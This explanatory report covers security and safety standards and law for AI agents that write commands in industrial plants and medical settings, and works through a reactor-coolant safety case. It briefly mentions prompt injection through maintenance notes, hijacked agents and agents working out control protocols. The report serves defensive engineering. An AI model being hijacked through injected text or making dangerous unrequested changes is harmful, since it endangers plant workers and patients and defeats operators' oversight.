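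When a physician approves the fortieth order of the afternoon from a one-line summary that the agent wrote, investigators can later see from the signature who accepted responsibility, but the patient is hardly safer. The patient may even be less safe if the pharmacist takes the signature as proof that the physician checked the dose.

People who approved each action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. If plant operators stopped the same share of dangerous commands, they would reduce the number reaching the equipment by a factor of 2.5, well short of the tenfold reduction that is the most an owner can claim for a layer in the ordinary control system. An owner can test its own reviewers by adapting Ghafouri's method, inserting known errors into simulated requests and recording how many the reviewers refuse and how long they take. Until then, it should give their approval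 no credit in a layer-of-protection calculation.

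## Standards and law that join security to safety

An owner that does not count human approval as a safeguard has to show by other means that its agent is safe enough. It may have to convince a safety assessor, an insurer or a regulator, who will look first to recognised standards. Most of these standards cover either security or safety, but an agent with write access needs both.

### Two separate traditions

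Safety standards grew out of accidents with equipment that had few links to outside networks. Engineers asked how often a valve would seize, or which design mistake would prevent an automatic shutdown. They rarely considered that someone might cause an accident deliberately. Once an assessor had accepted a safety controller, the safest course was to leave its software unchanged.

Security standards assume an adversary who looks for the weakest point. Researchers keep finding new flaws, so security teams want to install updates quickly. On a safety controller, this conflicts with the need to retest, because an update that closes a flaw may also change how the trip behaves.

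Security and safety engineering began to overlap as plants connected their controllers to office networks. Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of safety systems in the process industries. The assessment must identify the devices it covers, the threats to them and the possible consequences, then determine what further protection they need. An agent belongs in this assessment if its credentials give it access to the safety system or to any computer that can program that system.

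IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, explains how to coordinate safety and security work. Security measures should protect the safety functions, and safety measures should not weaken security. Each team makes its own assessment, then they resolve any conflicts together. For example, a security team may want a reactor's control panel to lock after five idle minutes, while the safety team needs operators to be able to close the feed at once. They could agree to keep the "close feed" button working on a locked panel.

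### Zones, use control and security levels

IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial control. Separate parts cover plant owners, the contractors who build control systems, and the makers of individual products.

The series divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. A chemical plant might put its safety controllers in one zone, ordinary controllers in a second and office computers in a third. If an agent on the office network adjusts a reactor's coolant, the owner can build a conduit that carries only coolant setpoints.

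In the IEC 62443 series, "use control" means enforcing authorization. IEC 62443-3-3 grades its requirements by security level, from 1 to 4. At level 1, a control system must be able to enforce the permissions of human users. The requirement extends to software and devices only from level 2, so a system built to level 1 may have no way to give an agent narrower rights than the program it runs in has.

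Level 4 adds dual approval, in which two people must approve an action that could seriously affect the process, such as a change to a critical setpoint. The standard advises against dual approval where safety needs an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. The requirement dates from 2013, before language-model agents, so a plant that uses it now should specify that an agent cannot be one of the two approvers, because the agent may repeat the first person's mistake.

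The levels describe what a system should withstand:

| Security level | Intended protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks using simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks using sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Attacks like those at level 3, with extensive resources and high motivation |

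An owner sets a target level for each zone. The target can differ across seven groups of requirements, so a zone may need level 3 for use control and only level 1 for confidentiality.

AI makes these definitions harder to apply. An owner may have chosen level 2 because few attackers understood its controllers, but the agents in the PLCBench tests often worked out the protocols on their own. An attacker with general skills and access to such an agent may now have some of the knowledge that the table lists only for level 3.

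### Why a security level cannot become a SIL

A safety integrity level (SIL) includes a numerical limit on failures, while a security level describes an attacker, so the levels do not correspond even though both scales run from 1 to 4.

Suppose hidden faults make a trip fail on 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. Suppose also that an intruder has disabled the trip on a fraction *q* of demands. The overall probability of failure is

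*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.005

This stays below the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 only if *q* is less than about 0.005. IEC 62443 provides no way to calculate *q* from a security level. Level 3 indicates the skills an attacker may have, but not how often such attackers try or succeed.

Even a measured *q* could mislead, because an intruder can deliberately combine failures that might otherwise coincide by chance, for example by disabling the trip before cutting the cooling. The risk can also change suddenly when someone publishes a flaw, whereas most parts wear out at a roughly predictable rate.

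A high security level also gives little protection against mistakes by an agent with valid credentials, so the owner needs to set the SIL and the security level separately. The SIL comes from the hazard analysis, and the security level should be high enough that engineers can rely on the trip still running the program they tested.

### Medical devices

ANSI/AAMI SW96, published in 2023, covers security risk management for medical device makers. It follows the same broad steps as ISO 14971, from analysis through control to monitoring after sale. The security and safety processes run side by side and exchange results. If the security team finds that an intruder could change an infusion rate, the safety team assesses the injury that could result. If the security team then proposes requiring a login, the safety team checks whether it could delay treatment.

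IEC 81001-5-1 covers the security work that makers of health software should do throughout a product's life, including threat analysis, testing and updates. It adapts the part of IEC 62443 on secure product development, so an infusion pump maker and a PLC maker now follow similar practices.

The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions, reissued in June 2025, also treats security risk separately from safety risk. Manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past failures, so the FDA recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It advises them to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It also asks them to analyse how one attack could harm several patients. A manufacturer could apply that analysis to an agent with authority over a whole ward.

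These documents mainly address manufacturers. If a hospital connects its own agent to a pump server, the pump maker's security file may not cover the agent. IEC 80001-1, a risk-management standard for connecting health software and devices to hospital networks, gives the hospital a process for assessing the combination.

### The joint guidance on AI in OT

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in industrial plants, covering machine learning, language models and agents. They warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models can produce plausible but false information.

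The agencies are less restrictive about AI outside safety decisions, but advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, and an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend using a safety threshold, another sensor or a change of state to trigger human involvement.

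They also recommend pushing data from the OT network to the AI system without giving that system a lasting connection back in. They favour one-way transfer where data must pass to a business network. A plant that follows this strictly can use AI for advice, but an agent with write access needs a route into the OT network. An owner who allows such a route departs from the preferred design and should be able to explain why. The owner could make a command gate the only route in.

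The agencies also recommend that logs record an AI identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts, so that an agent's command does not appear under an operator's name. They recommend that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set performance and safety thresholds for doing so. Owners should also add AI system failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system.

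Owners can support these measures through contracts. The guidance suggests asking vendors to disclose AI features, to report signs that the AI may act wrongly, and to let the operator switch those features off. Disclosure matters because owners cannot assess an agent's permissions if they don't know that a software update has added it.

All of this is voluntary. The document imposes no requirements and leaves existing legal duties unchanged.

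### Whether existing standards are enough

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which helped develop IEC 62443, considers the existing standards largely sufficient. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he argues that a plant following the series "should have little risk from embedded AI" because zones and conduits allow only communication the owner has explicitly permitted, which by default blocks AI from reaching anything outside its zone.

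This is a good argument about data leaving a plant or an AI feature contacting its vendor. The same article cites an IBM study in which 13% of organizations reported breaches involving their AI, and 97% of those organizations lacked proper AI access controls. The breaches were in business systems, but they suggest that many AI incidents arise from familiar security gaps.

The argument is weaker for an agent that an owner has allowed to write setpoints. A conduit that permits coolant setpoints will also carry one that is wrong for the reactor's present state, and an agent inside the zone may not need to cross a conduit. In the same article, Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells remote-access products for OT, is more cautious. He wants AI tools isolated from production equipment, with human approval before anyone implements their recommendations on critical infrastructure.

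Others argue instead that current standards do not fit agents in OT. CISA notes that international AI standards are mostly designed for office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents for power systems, robots and vehicles, computing facilities, and communication networks. They found no standardized way to evaluate trustworthiness in any of the four fields, and little integration of formal verification with monitoring during operation. They propose graded certification like that used in aviation.

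This position is right about the agent itself. No established standard specifies how to measure the rate at which a language model makes dangerous changes, or how much testing a new version needs. But existing standards already cover much of the surrounding work. An assessor can use IEC 62443 to check the agent's routes and permissions, and IEC 61511 to check the trip. Reynolds's claim holds best where the agent cannot write, and the need for new standards grows as the agent's commands have more effect on the process.

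### European law

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for AI that controls equipment do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

High-risk systems face duties on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Which date applies depends on where the agent works:

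| Agent | Legal route | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment | AI Act together with medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery that needs outside assessment | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | By 2 August 2028 |

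The amended definition of "safety component" covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and also one whose failure or malfunction would endanger them. Software used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

An agent that a water utility uses to save chlorine is probably a safety component, even if the supplier calls its job optimisation, because a malfunction could send out a toxic dose. If the pump is too small to deliver a toxic dose, the supplier has a stronger case that the agent is not a safety component. The utility would then have fewer duties because it had removed the danger, which seems sensible.

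The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where medical device law already gives equal protection and the AI Act's requirements can be limited. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), written after the provisional deal in May, contrasts this limited mechanism with machinery's full exemption from direct application of the act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the exemption for machinery, giving the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. It argues that manufacturers will have no equivalent AI-specific rules until the Commission adds them to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards until then, but the article points out that a standard cannot replace a legal duty.

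Other regulated products face the same delay as machinery, because the AI Act's requirements for them also start in August 2028. The greater risk is that the Commission finishes the new machinery rules late or adopts weaker ones. The European Union requires these rules to reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs and reporting serious incidents.

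The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazardous situation. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and keep changing their behaviour. These rules might not cover a fixed language model that sends ordinary commands to a robot arm.

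Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

### United States law and NIST's work

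The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so binding duties come mainly from rules for particular sectors. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of many connected medical devices to plan for vulnerabilities, provide updates and list their software components. A maker seeking clearance for a connected pump must comply, but the section does not regulate a hospital's later decision to give an agent access to the pump, because the hospital is not the manufacturer.

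Plants that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must follow the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule. It requires them to have written procedures for changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to consider how a change would affect safety before making it. Like-for-like replacements are exempt, but an agent that makes more than 1,000 coolant decisions a day would be hard to describe as a like-for-like replacement for an operator who made ten.

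NIST's work on agent identity is at a much earlier stage and creates no duties. NIST (2026) released its concept paper on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. Identiverse's conference notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The NCCoE has not yet published a draft project description.

The project focuses on businesses, and its web page gives deploying code as an example of an agent's action. It may improve the tokens and logs that a plant uses, but so far it does not address whether a valve is safe to open. The page now uses the term "SI agents" because, as ExecutiveGov reports, an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under the order, both terms cover the same technologies.

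The main documents therefore differ in force:

| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amended AI Act | Binding; most high-risk duties start in 2027 or 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding; applies from January 2027 |
| Section 524B | Binding on makers of connected medical devices it covers |
| Process safety management rule | Binding on plants it covers |
| IEC 62443, IEC 61511, SW96, IEC 81001-5-1 | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them |
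| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Not binding, but describes what reviewers expect |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary |
| NIST concept paper | Early consultation |

### A safety case for one agent

A safety case combines the security and safety evidence in one argument. The reactor agent described earlier makes 1,000 changes to the coolant flow each day. In the safety case, the owner might claim that the reactor will burst no more than 5 times per million years while the agent controls the flow.

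Suppose the agent starts ten dangerous losses of cooling a year and a minimum flow in the ordinary controller stops nine of them. That leaves one demand a year on the trip. The owner has installed a better trip, which develops one hidden dangerous fault per 1,000 years, and staff test it every year. If demands come at random, about 37% of such faults will meet a demand before the next test. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100, so the expected rate is

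0.001 × 0.37 × 0.01 = 0.0000037

or 3.7 bursts per million years. This meets the target, provided each part of the argument holds:

| Argument | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts no more than ten dangerous losses of cooling a year | A trial in which the agent proposes changes and operators decide | Normal operation resembles the trial; nobody hijacks the agent |
| The minimum flow stops nine in ten | Requests for lower flows in every operating phase | The agent cannot change the minimum; the feed releases no more heat than in the analysis |
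| The trip works independently | Failure data, yearly tests and attempts to reach it with the agent's credentials | Staff do not leave the trip open to reprogramming |
| The relief valve can handle the full event | Size calculation and inspection records | Nobody can isolate the valve by command |
| Losing authority leaves the reactor safe | Tests of refusal, expiry and revocation in each phase | The local controller keeps its power and sensor readings |

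The first line is the hardest to support. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 change in 36,500 is dangerous, the owner would need a trial of about 109,000 changes with no dangerous ones, which would take nearly four months. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and does not cover attacks.

The owner can make the case depend less on that trial. Even if a faulty or hijacked agent caused constant demands, each hidden fault in the trip would cause only one failed response before staff repaired it. The reactor would therefore burst at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or ten times per million years. If the owner halved the trip's fault rate, the target would hold however often the agent erred. This assumes that the agent cannot alter the trip or the relief valve, and that the extra demands do not wear them out.

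### What to reopen after a change

A safety case describes a particular agent with particular tools and permissions. When any of these change, the owner has to decide which evidence still applies.

| Part of the case | Model update | New tool | Wider permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | Repeat the trial | Repeat the trial | Repeat the trial |
| Minimum flow | Keep if the possible commands are unchanged | Check whether the tool can change it | Recalculate if the agent can also change the feed |
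| Independent trip | Keep the access tests; recheck how often it acts | Repeat the access tests | Repeat the access tests |
| Relief valve | Keep | Check whether the tool can isolate it | Recalculate its capacity if the feed can increase |
| Response to lost authority | Retest unfinished operations | Retest with the new tool in use | Retest every phase the permission affects |

A model update can change how the agent behaves without changing its access. If the new version doubled the demands on the trip to two a year, the expected rate of bursts would rise from 3.7 to about 5.7 per million years and miss the target. A supplier may also release another update before the owner has finished a four-month trial. The owner can stay on the old version during the trial, or install a trip good enough that the error rate matters less.

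Even a new read-only tool can make it necessary to review the safety case again. Access to maintenance notes gives the agent no new commands, but a note could contain a prompt injection. A wider permission can undermine several parts of the safety case at once. If the agent is allowed to raise the feed as well as reduce the coolant, the old minimum coolant flow may no longer remove enough heat.

Changing a system can also create legal obligations. A grace period covers high-risk AI systems already on the EU market before the new duties begin, but it ends for a system whose design changes significantly. Under the Machinery Regulation, a factory can take on the manufacturer's duties if it changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan and the change creates a danger that requires new protective devices and alterations to the safety controls. In the United States, the FDA can approve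 a plan for certain device changes in advance, so the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each one.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose checking compliance continuously. Their measure is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(*S*(*t*), *B*)

where *B* is the range of behaviour and conditions covered by certification, *S*(*t*) is the system's present state, and *d* is the distance between them. The result is zero while the system stays within the certified range. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can calculate this as a single number in practice, so an operator would have to monitor several indirect measures. They have no tests on real or simulated systems and no thresholds for a particular industry, so an owner cannot use ARC-2 as evidence that an agent is safe.

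Some of its rules are still useful for writing a change procedure. Clear signs of trouble can reduce an agent's authority automatically, but only a person may widen it. If the surroundings have changed, for instance because the plant uses a new raw material, the owner should repeat the certification instead of blaming the agent. Any confirmed failure should become a test that later versions must pass.

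Eide and Holt also distinguish withdrawing authority from stopping a machine. A robot that loses its authority while lifting a patient should first bring the patient to a supported position, then hand over to a person or make a controlled stop. They leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws authority needs a SIL. The mechanism would need one in the reactor's safety case if the owner relied on it to close the feed and prevent a burst.
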